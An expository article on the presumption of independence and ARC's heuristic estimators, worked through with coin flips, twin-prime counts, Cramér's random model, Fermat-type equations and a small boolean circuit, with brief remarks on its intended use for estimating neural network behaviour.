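# The presumption of independence: a default for combining heuristic arguments about a model

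## What the presumption of independence is and why a default is needed

The presumption of independence is a rule for estimating quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. When a reasoner has estimates of two quantities and knows nothing about how they relate, the rule is to estimate their product by multiplying the two estimates, and to keep that result until somebody finds a connection. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way, usually without stating the rule. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named the rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and asked whether a computer program could apply it reliably. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from behaving in ways their developers did not intend. They eventually wanted to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its structure,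 without having to run it on many examples.

### Two flips of an unknown coin

A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Let X be 1 if the first flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let Y record the second flip in the same way. The expectation of X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Because X can only be 0 or 1, E[X] is the probability that X is 1. Each coin is equally likely to be drawn, so E[X] = E[Y] = (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1/2.

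Two quantities X and Y are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The expectation of their product is then the product of their expectations, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands heads with probability 0.1, and we draw one at random and flip it twice. Let X be 1 if the first flip is heads and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the second flip. Each flip has a 1/2 chance of heads, so if the flips were independent, the chance of two heads would be 1/4. But a head on the first flip is evidence that we drew the heads-heavy coin, which makes a second head more likely. The true chance of two heads is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is 0.41. The difference, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is the covariance of X and Y, which is 0.16 here.

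If we know which coin was drawn from the bag, we can multiply the probabilities again. For the heads-heavy coin, each flip lands heads with probability 0.9, regardless of how the other lands. Statisticians say that X and Y are conditionally independent given the coin, meaning that they are related only through which coin was drawn.

According to the presumption of independence, a reasoner who has never heard of the bag and knows only that each flip lands heads half the time should say 1/4. For events, a reasoner who has estimates of P(A) and P(B) but doesn't know how A and B are related estimates P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). For quantities, the reasoner likewise estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. This second version assumes only zero covariance, which is weaker than independence. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² have zero covariance even though X determines X².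 For events, zero covariance and independence are equivalent.

Mark Xu, one of the paper's three authors, described the correction in an interview with Filan (2023). To estimate the expected product of four quantities, the reasoner starts by multiplying their expectations. If someone then notices that two of the quantities, A and B, are correlated, the reasoner replaces E[A]E[B] with E[A]E[B] plus their covariance, which is exactly E[AB]. For the coins, this gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

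ARC took the rule from number theory. The mathematician Terence Tao set out two forms of it in a 2012 blog post, which Christiano and colleagues quote without proposing changes. Under Tao's "basic heuristic", events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were jointly independent. Under his "advanced heuristic", events with an obvious correlation and no other suspected one should behave as if they were conditionally independent, given whatever is causing the correlation. The basic heuristic gives 0.25 for two heads. A reasoner who learns about the bag can use the advanced one, multiply separately for each coin, and get 0.41.

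That answer is exact only because the bag is the sole link between the flips. If the person flipping also tended to repeat the previous throw, 0.41 would be wrong too, and the reasoner would have no warning. The advanced heuristic still presumes independence, but only after accounting for one known cause of dependence. Tao leaves it to the mathematician to judge what counts as an "obvious reason", and ARC hopes to replace that judgement with a definite procedure.

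Much of this reasoning concerns things that are not random, such as whether a given number is prime. The probabilities describe what someone with limited time to compute knows about them. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC gives the example of an observer who assigns a 52 percent chance to one party winning an election and a 50 percent chance to the trillionth digit of π being even, and sees no correlation between the two. The digit has a definite value, but 50 percent is a sensible best guess for an observer who has not computed it.

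### Why some default is unavoidable

Knowing P(A) and P(B) settles surprisingly little about P(A and B). The two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all, and they must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1. So

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

and every value in that range is possible. Two events of probability 1/2 may never coincide, or always, or anything in between.

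For rare events, the range is enormous in relative terms. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. If they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times greater. ARC stipulates that the analyst understands the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent. Someone who only presumed independence would also arrive at 10⁻¹⁸, but with much less justification.

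Reporting only the range is safe, but a long calculation combines such ranges at every step, and the final range tends to be the whole interval from 0 to 1. Anyone who needs a single number has to choose a point in the range, and the midpoint looks like the neutral choice.

It is a bad choice, and Christiano and colleagues built an estimator on it to show why. An argument, for this estimator, is a proof that some quantity lies between a lower and an upper bound. Its estimate is the midpoint between the best lower bound and the best upper bound so far. Take A and B, each equal to 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either. The product AB is 1 when both are 1. All that anyone can prove is that AB is 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2. It does the same for the other three cases:

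| Case | Midpoint estimate | Presumption of independence |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |

Exactly one of the four cases holds, so the probabilities have to sum to 1. The midpoints sum to 2.

Taking into account that A and B each have probability 1/2 fixes the midpoint estimator for two events, but not for three. With two events, the probability of AB must lie between 0 and 1/2, so the midpoint is 1/4, as it should be. With three events of probability 1/2, each of the eight possible combinations also has a probability between 0 and 1/2, so the eight midpoints of 1/4 again sum to 2 rather than 1. Even for two events, the midpoint can imply a correlation that nothing the reasoner knows supports. If A and B each have probability 0.1, the midpoint for AB is 0.05, which means that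 B happens half the time when A does, five times its usual rate.

The case for multiplying is that a reasoner who knows of no relation has no reason to favor either a positive or a negative correlation. This is a good argument against leaning in either direction, but it doesn't show that the true value is near the product. In the detector example, the two could differ by a factor of a trillion.

The maximum entropy rule is a better alternative than the midpoint. It selects the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. When only P(A) and P(B) are known, that distribution makes A and B independent, so the rule agrees with the presumption of independence. The two can differ once a calculation has intermediate steps. Xu told Filan that ARC had tried many approaches of this kind and found them all unsatisfying. In his example, a circuit outputs its two inputs, A and B,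 each on or off. Suppose we add a gate that computes "A and B" but whose output connects to nothing. A rule that maximizes uncertainty about every wire, including the useless one, will push the probability of "A and B" up towards 50 percent. It can do that only by making A and B likelier or by correlating them, so a gate with no effect on the output changes the estimate of the inputs. Applying the rule only to the joint distribution of A and B, instead of to every wire, would avoid this, but it requires handling that joint distribution directly, which is rarely feasible for a large circuit.

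### Heuristic estimators

ARC calls an argument that relies on the presumption of independence a heuristic argument. It proceeds by deduction, like a proof, but ends in an estimate that a later argument can overturn. Christiano and colleagues give an example involving SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. There are too many 256-bit inputs to check whether any of them produces all zeros, but we can estimate the probability with ordinary mathematics and three presumptions of independence. First, if the inputs to each internal operation are independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Second, if the output bits are independent of each other, a given input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. Third, if the 2²⁵⁶ different inputs behave independently, the chance that at least one produces all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), or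 about 63 percent.

To make this style of reasoning something a machine can check, the paper starts from the proof verifier, an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. It can't return "don't know", so it must give an estimate even when it has no arguments, and that first estimate may be poor. For example, an estimator that only multiplied probabilities according to a statement's logical form would give nearly every claim of the form "all numbers have this property" a probability of zero, because such a claim joins infinitely many statements with "and".

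The estimator takes a set of heuristic arguments because a single one, unlike a valid proof, doesn't settle a question. Alice may have a reason to think a claim is true and Bob a reason to think it is false, and the estimate should reflect both. The estimator doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the true value. The first proof was valid, yet it moved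 the estimate away from the truth. Because valid arguments can do this, the 2022 paper does not require every argument to improve the estimate.

It does require six other things:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant is that constant, whatever the arguments. This covers only constants written out as such: the estimate of 2 must be 2, but the estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4 until an argument does the multiplication.
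- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** For any proof that X is at least zero there is a matching heuristic argument. Once the estimator has that argument, its estimate of X is never negative, whatever else it reads.
- **Independence of irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
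- **Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.** Hearing the same arguments twice, or in another order, changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The midpoint estimator respects proofs and is unaffected by repetition and order, so those requirements alone do not make an estimator sensible. The linearity requirement rules it out. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements, and the one they worked out in most detail can give a negative estimate for a square.

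Part of the difficulty is that two of the six requirements have no exact statement. Nobody has defined when an argument is "irrelevant", or what counts as "a reason to think that X and Y are related", and the requirement that gives the paper its title depends on the second definition. The 2024 paper left both informal and turned instead to the principle that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Before the estimator receives the first square root, the best guess about its next estimate is still 90, because if it were anything else, the estimate should already have changed. In October 2024 ARC still listed finding the right formal requirements among its open subproblems.

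### Chance and defeasibility

An estimate of this kind can be wrong in two quite different ways, and the probability attached to it covers only one of them.

In the bag-of-coins example, suppose somebody draws a coin, flips it twice, and puts it back, and does this a hundred times. A reasoner who presumes independence expects 25 pairs of heads, give or take about 4. That margin covers only chance variation, assuming the flips are unrelated. When the reasoner learns what coins the bag holds, the estimate rises to 41, a change of almost four times the margin. Christiano and colleagues call an estimate defeasible when a new consideration can overturn it in this way. The original margin could not account for this change because the reasoner calculated it by assuming that the flips were independent.

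The presumption of independence can be wrong even when it gives a probability of 100 percent. For example, it gives that probability to the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in every pair is even and 2 is the only even prime.

A missed correlation often makes one answer wrong but leaves another intact. The same paper gives the example of fifteen balls on a frictionless pool table with a line across the middle. All of them start at random places in the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the problem is to estimate the chance that most are on the left after twenty seconds. Describing the table exactly takes sixty numbers, four for each ball. If the balls are independent, four numbers are enough, and the calculation puts the answer extremely close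 to 50 percent, with a slight bias to the left that decays exponentially. This calculation overlooks the possibility that all fifteen balls start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, far enough apart never to collide, and so stay on the left for a long time. The probability of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the elapsed time. That is slower than exponential decay, so for large t this possibility accounts for most of the bias. The answer of about 50 percent still holds, but the estimate of how far the true figure is from 50 percent is wrong.

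There is no formula for how likely such a discovery is. A reasoner can search for overlooked connections, and the estimate deserves trust roughly in proportion to how thorough that search has been.

### A third option for neural networks

Developers today learn how a neural network behaves mainly by running it on examples. This works badly for failures too rare to turn up in testing, and for inputs unlike any in the test. In ARC's example of the three conditions, finding the one flagged output would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Testing also doesn't explain the behavior it finds. If a circuit returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly returns 1 most of the time, but the tester still doesn't know why.

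Researchers have two established ways of looking inside a model instead. Interpretability research tries to describe how a network works in terms people can understand, and formal verification tries to prove that the network has some property. Christiano and colleagues doubt that either will work for the largest models, because a network may not work in a way people can follow, and even simple properties of small networks may be too hard to prove. They offer heuristic arguments as a "third option". A machine could check these arguments, as it checks proofs, but their conclusions would remain open to revision, like those of interpretability research. Jenner's outside summary, *ARC paper* (2022), also places heuristic arguments between the two, since they need neither a human reader nor complete certainty.

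According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof about a network has to allow for every way in which the network's parts might interact, including ways that make no practical difference. Each possible interaction adds an error term that must be given its worst-case value, so the guarantee weakens as the terms add up. Most of these interactions probably do nothing, but an absence of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly spread, though few mathematicians doubt it. The presumption of independence avoids the need to prove absence by treating each interaction as absent until someone finds it.

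Interpretability researchers already reason this way implicitly. ARC's example is an image-recognition network in which one neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. Researchers conclude that the first neuron's activation helps cause the second's. Strictly, they should rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect, but they assume there is none because nobody has found one.

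Unlike interpretability, ARC's approach does not require a person to understand the explanation of a network or the estimate made from it. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. The approach therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and on whatever process searches for the correlations it should take into account. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can turn out to be wrong because its author failed to notice an interaction.

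Xu was working on one application, detecting when a model behaves well for an unusual reason, and told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was "that we just get nothing". Work on estimation itself has since gone better. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that a refined version of a method from the 2022 paper significantly outperforms random sampling on wide networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure that the presumption of independence would fail to account for.

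## Prime numbers and Fermat's equation

Number theorists have relied on the presumption of independence for about a century, and a computer can check many of their estimates against exact counts. The primes therefore show how far off these estimates can be, and how much of the error a reasoner can remove by noticing one correlation at a time.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. To estimate how many lie below a large number N, Christiano and colleagues start from the prime number theorem, which implies that a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability for x + 2 is practically the same. Someone who knows nothing about how the two events relate multiplies the probabilities and expects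 N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8, so the estimate is 5,239 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

The estimate N/(ln N)² increases without limit as N grows. If the reasoner also presumes that different values of x are independent, the twin prime conjecture gets a probability of 1.

The same steps also give 5,239 pairs for x and x + 1, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

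In both problems the reasoner overlooked divisibility by 2. One of x and x + 1 is always even, so they are almost never both prime. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two unrelated numbers. The estimate for twin primes should therefore double.

The other primes pull the estimate back down. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. For x and x + 2 to avoid it, x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens only a third of the time. The correction for 3 is therefore (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, x has to avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the correction is

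(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

The correction is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7 and 99/100 for 11. Starting from the factor of 2 for the prime 2, the running product goes 2, 1.5, 1.406, 1.367, 1.354, and settles at about 1.320, which raises the estimate by 32 percent. Mathematicians write this limit as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.660... is the twin prime constant, the product of the corrections for all odd primes.

The same method corrects the estimate for x and x + 1. One of the two numbers is always even, so the correction for the prime 2 is zero, which makes the whole product zero. For x, x + 2 and x + 4, the correction for 3 is zero because one of the three is always a multiple of 3, and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. For x and x + 6, which leave the same remainder when divided by 3, the correction for 3 is 3/2, compared with 3/4 for twin primes, so primes that differ by 6 should be twice as common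 as twin primes.

The estimate of 5,239 also has a cruder error. It uses 1/ln N as the density of primes all the way up to N, but that is the density near N, and smaller numbers are prime more often. Using the density at each x instead replaces N/(ln N)² with the integral of 1/(ln x)² from 2 to N.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 | Pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| N/(ln N)² | 5,239 | −36% |
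| Integral of 1/(ln x)² | 6,247 | −24% |
| 1.320 × N/(ln N)² | 6,917 | −15% |
| 1.320 × integral of 1/(ln x)² | 8,248 | +1% |
| True count | 8,169 | |

The last estimate is 79 pairs too high. If twin primes were randomly distributed with this density, the count would typically vary by about 91, the square root of 8,248, so the error in this range needs no further explanation.

Chance matters much more over a short stretch. Between 10,000 and 10,100, Christiano and colleagues expect about one pair, and they would not be too surprised by none or by several. There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the correction factor of 1.320, the expected number is about 1.6, and four or more would turn up about 7 percent of the time.

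### A random model of the primes

In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned this style of reasoning into a model. The model includes each whole number n from 3 upwards in a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Whatever holds for almost every such set is a prediction about the primes.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model justifies about 30 percent. They don't put much weight on these figures, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

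The model is wrong if taken literally, because it implies infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. The usual fix is to remove the multiples of small primes and then raise the probability that each remaining number is prime. This reproduces the corrections for twin primes.

Cramér's model fails more subtly in short intervals. In the model, for any fixed exponent λ greater than 2, every interval from x to x + (ln x)^λ contains very nearly (ln x)^(λ−1) members of the set once x is large enough. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that, however large x gets, some of these intervals contain a fixed percentage more primes than the model predicts, and others contain a fixed percentage fewer. The shortfall can reach nearly 11 percent for λ just above 2. For λ = 3, Maier's argument gives deviations of around half a percent.

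A number just below a million is prime if no prime below 1,000 divides it. If we presume that divisibility by each of these primes p is independent, we can multiply together all the factors (1 − 1/p) to estimate that 8.1 percent of such numbers are prime. The true figure is about 7.2 percent. Divisibility by different primes isn't quite independent, because the product of a number's distinct prime factors can't exceed the number itself. For example, no number below a million is a multiple of 101, 103 and 107, since their product is 1,113,121. Multiples of different primes therefore overlap less than independence implies, so together they cover more numbers and leave fewer primes.

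Maier found a way to extend this discrepancy to very large numbers. Let P be the product of all primes up to some bound. Adding a multiple of P to a number does not change which of those primes divide it, so the stretch just after any multiple of P has the same pattern of small factors as the stretch just after zero. If that pattern leaves unusually few numbers without small factors, there are fewer candidates for primes and, on average, fewer primes. A stretch of a different length can have a surplus.

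The model therefore has to exclude the multiples of more than a few fixed primes. In the 1990s Andrew Granville proposed deleting the multiples of every prime up to about ln x, then drawing at random from the numbers that remain. This changes Cramér's well-known prediction that the largest gaps between consecutive primes near x are about (ln x)² long. Granville's version predicts gaps at least 1.12 times as long.

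Another failure concerns the remainders that primes leave on division by 4. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3, and at most cutoffs up to a million, more primes leave 3, although the obvious guess is that neither is favored. Below a million, 39,322 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 39,175 leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians call this the Chebyshev bias. Roughly, the primes and their powers taken together split evenly between the two remainders, and since the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, the primes themselves lean slightly towards 3. In the comments on *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a LessWrong post, one reader offered $500 for interesting cases in which a naive heuristic misleads and only a much more sophisticated argument corrects it. The Chebyshev bias was the best example that reader had found.

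Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone could reach any conclusion if they were allowed to prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. This rules it out as a general repair. Suppose somebody wants to support a false claim that holds for one random set in a million. Under the model, a random set is far less likely than that to have the first hundred primes as its first hundred members. The statement "either my claim is true or the first hundred members are the first hundred primes" is true of the primes and easy to prove. But nearly all the random sets that satisfy it do so because the false claim holds for them. A good estimator would have to distinguish relevant properties from contrived ones.

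### Where the twin prime conjecture stands

In the 1920s G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that the estimate with the factor 2C₂ is asymptotically exact, with no further correlation left to account for. Counts of twin primes agree with this, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many. *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (November 2026) notes that there is still no proven lower bound of the order of N/(ln N)², so nobody can guarantee any fixed fraction of the predicted pairs. *The Hardy-Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* (2026) derives the full count, but only by assuming another unproved conjecture. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discussed in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, has not settled the matter either.

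Mathematicians have proved weaker versions of the conjecture. One version relaxes the requirement that both numbers be prime. According to Plus Maths' *Elusive twins*, Chen Jingrun proved in 1966 that there are infinitely many pairs in which one number is prime and the other is either prime or a product of two primes. Other versions allow a larger gap. Lewulis's *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) reports that Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70,000,000 apart, James Maynard lowered this bound to 600, and the collaborative Polymath project lowered it to 246. That record stood for about twelve years, until August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann reached 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026). Within days, work with AI produced several smaller bounds, including 188 from Anthropic and 186 from OpenAI.

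The methods behind the gap of 186 probably cannot reduce it to 2. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who obtained the bound, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture was still far off. Even if mathematicians assume a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed, these methods only reach 6. The parity barrier prevents them from going lower. On their own, they cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, so they cannot separate primes from products of two primes. Su does not expect more refined calculation to overcome this.

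### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, so the right answer is known for every n. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published a probabilistic argument for the theorem in 1971, and Christiano and colleagues work through essentially the same argument.

When n = 4 and a ≥ b, the sum a⁴ + b⁴ is greater than a⁴ and at most 2a⁴. For a = 6, that range contains 1,296 whole numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, one for each b from 1 to 6, and one is a fourth power, 7⁴ = 2,401. If the two properties are independent, a given number in the range has both with probability 6/1,296 × 1/1,296, or 1 in 279,936. The chance that at least one of the 1,296 numbers has both is then about 1 in 216, or 0.5 percent.

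The probability of 1 in 279,936 combines the random choice of a number with the reasoner's ignorance of where the sums and the fourth powers lie. It cannot be an actual frequency, because among 1,296 numbers the share with both properties is either zero or at least 1 in 1,296.

Repeating this for every a, and presuming that different values of a are independent, gives the chance that the equation has any solution. It is 100 percent for n = 2 and n = 3, 2.8 percent for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5, and 0.005 percent for all larger n together. The expected number of solutions behaves like the sum of 1/aⁿ⁻² over all a. This sum is finite for n ≥ 4 and infinite for n = 2 and n = 3, though for n = 3 it grows very slowly as more values of a are added.

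Christiano and colleagues then revise the estimate for n = 4 as they notice correlations:

| What the reasoner takes into account | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the default | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers are both denser at the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

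Checking a = 6 takes one subtraction. The difference 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296, so it is not a fourth power. There may be no deeper reason for this, since it had a probability of 99.5 percent under the default. Still, the check removes the largest single contribution to the 2.8 percent.

The next revision accounts for how solutions at different values of a are related. If a, b and c solve the equation, so does every multiple of them, such as 2a, 2b and 2c. Conversely, if a and b share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution. A reasoner who has found no smaller solution therefore only needs to consider a and b with no common factor. About 61 percent of pairs (6/π²) have no common factor, so the estimate is multiplied by that fraction.

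For a given a, the sums a⁴ + b⁴ are concentrated near the bottom of their range, because b⁴ is small compared with a⁴ for most values of b. Fourth powers are also somewhat closer together there. Two sets concentrated in the same part of a range share more values on average than two evenly spread sets, which raises the estimate by 18 percent.

Remainders on division by 5 can raise or lower the chance of a solution. If 5 divides neither a nor b, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, which no fourth power does, so there is no solution. If 5 divides exactly one of them, the sum leaves a remainder of 1, as does every fourth power that is not a multiple of 5, so the sum is much more likely than a random number of its size to be a fourth power. On balance, the estimate goes up by a third. Other divisors require similar adjustments, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it.

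Fermat proved that n = 4 has no solutions, so the true probability is zero. The last two revisions rest on sound observations but moved the estimate away from the truth, from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. None of the four revisions came close to changing the conclusion. Checking more cases is a better use of effort, because the chance of a solution falls quickly as a grows. Christiano and colleagues find that a modest number of checks brings the probability of no solution for any n above 3 to 99.99 percent.

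### Why the default fails for cubes

For n = 3, the default predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If the expected number were three, a search would find none about 5 percent of the time, so this result alone is a reason for suspicion but hardly a refutation. Allowing for multiples reduces the expected number by the same 39 percent as before, to roughly 1.8, which makes an empty search even less surprising but leaves the predicted total infinite.

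The correlation that matters is harder to see. If a³ + b³ = c³, then this equation also holds:

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

The three expressions in brackets are whole numbers, so they form a new solution, which is not a multiple of the old one. If one of them is negative, moving its term to the other side makes every term positive. Applying the formula to the new solution gives another, and so on forever. The numbers grow very quickly because each step involves ninth powers.

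The default treated every value of a as a separate chance of finding a solution, and infinitely many small chances added up to certainty. But the chances at large values of a depend on whether there are solutions at small ones. Christiano and colleagues report that, on a much more careful analysis, every large solution comes from a smaller one through this formula. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so once the reasoner has checked the small values and found none, the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

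Closely related equations can have infinitely many solutions. For a³ + b³ = 9c³, one solution is a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, since 1 + 8 = 9, and a similar process keeps producing new solutions from it. The default estimates the average number of solutions to such equations reasonably well, but any particular equation tends to have either infinitely many or almost none. A reasoner who knows about the formula therefore still has to search among small numbers to learn which way to revise the estimate.

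No such formula spoils the estimate for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, which Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 has no solution in positive whole numbers. As with cubes, the default predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Multiplying densities as before, and ignoring shared factors and remainders, gives roughly 0.1 × ln N expected solutions with a, b and c up to N. That is only about one solution for N of a few hundred thousand, so two centuries without a counterexample were weak evidence for his conjecture.

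In 1988 Noam Elkies proved him wrong. Roger Frye then found the smallest solution by computer:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Before anyone looked at their algebra, the evidence about the cubic and quartic equations was the same. The default estimate for each was infinitely many solutions, with the count growing logarithmically, but a search had found none. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic as the exception, and expect that solutions usually exist when the default predicts a sparse set of them.

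## A small logic circuit whose gates share inputs

In number theory, somebody had to think of each correlation before they could account for it in the estimate. Correlations are easier to find in a computation, because its description lists every step. If the inputs are independent, two intermediate results can be correlated only when some input feeds into both.

A boolean circuit is a list of values that starts with input bits z1, z2, ..., zn, each 0 or 1. Each later entry, called a gate, combines two earlier values using an operation such as AND (1 if both are 1), OR (1 if at least one is 1) or XOR (1 if exactly one is 1). The last gate gives the output. Christiano and colleagues propose testing heuristic estimators by having them estimate how often a given circuit outputs 1 when every input is an independent fair coin flip. They see this problem as related to checking whether a logical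 formula is true for every input, and expect it to be simpler than estimating claims about infinitely many numbers.

According to Najm's *Statistical Estimation of the Signal Probability in VLSI Circuits*, chip designers estimate the fraction of time that a point in a chip spends at 1 because it helps predict how much power the chip will use and how easily engineers can test it. Both computing that fraction exactly and finding any guaranteed bounds tighter than 0 and 1 are NP-hard, which means that no known method for either is fast on every circuit. Some designers therefore assumed that all points in the circuit were independent, which was very fast but could be very inaccurate.

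### Treating every gate's inputs as independent

The simplest algorithm goes through the circuit once and gives each gate a probability of being 1. Every input gets 1/2. If a gate's two inputs have probabilities p and q, the algorithm assigns:

- **AND:** pq
- **OR:** 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
- **XOR:** p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Consider a circuit with three inputs, much like one that Christiano and colleagues use and with the same probabilities:

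g1 = z1 AND (z2 OR z3)

g2 = z3 AND (z1 OR z2)

output = g1 XOR g2

Each OR gate has probability 3/4, so g1 and g2 each have probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. For the output, the algorithm gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 percent. With only eight possible inputs, we can check this by hand:

| z1, z2, z3 | g1 | g2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
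| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 in two cases out of eight, or 25 percent, so the estimate is almost twice the true value.

The algorithm's estimates are exact until the last gate. In g1, the OR combines z2 with z3, and the AND combines the result with z1, which the OR did not use. The same is true of g2, so 3/8 is correct for both. Only the XOR combines two values that depend on the same inputs. If z1 and z3 are both 1, then g1 and g2 are both 1 whatever z2 is. This happens a quarter of the time, whereas if g1 and g2 were independent, they would both be 1 with probability 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, about 14 percent.

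Knowing how often both gates are 1 is enough to repair the estimate. The XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is, so its probability is

P(g1) + P(g2) − 2 × P(g1 and g2).

With 9/64 as the last probability, this gives 30/64. With the true value of 2/8, it gives 3/8 + 3/8 − 4/8 = 2/8, which is exact.

In a larger circuit, a reasoner may discover the correlation in stages. In an example from ARC, eight inputs feed two halves of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates (a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), and a final OR gate joins the halves. The output is always 1, but a reasoner who assumes that the halves are independent and that each is 1 half the time would estimate the probability of a 1 as 0.75.

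The first clue is the pattern of NOT gates. At the input layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none, so corresponding values are always opposite. In later layers, the NOT gates match. Without a known pattern in the AND and OR gates, the best guess is that the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −1/8 at the final gate. This observation is correct and relevant, but it raises the estimate only to 0.78125. The second clue is that each AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. The two halves therefore always compute opposite values, and the estimate rises to 1.

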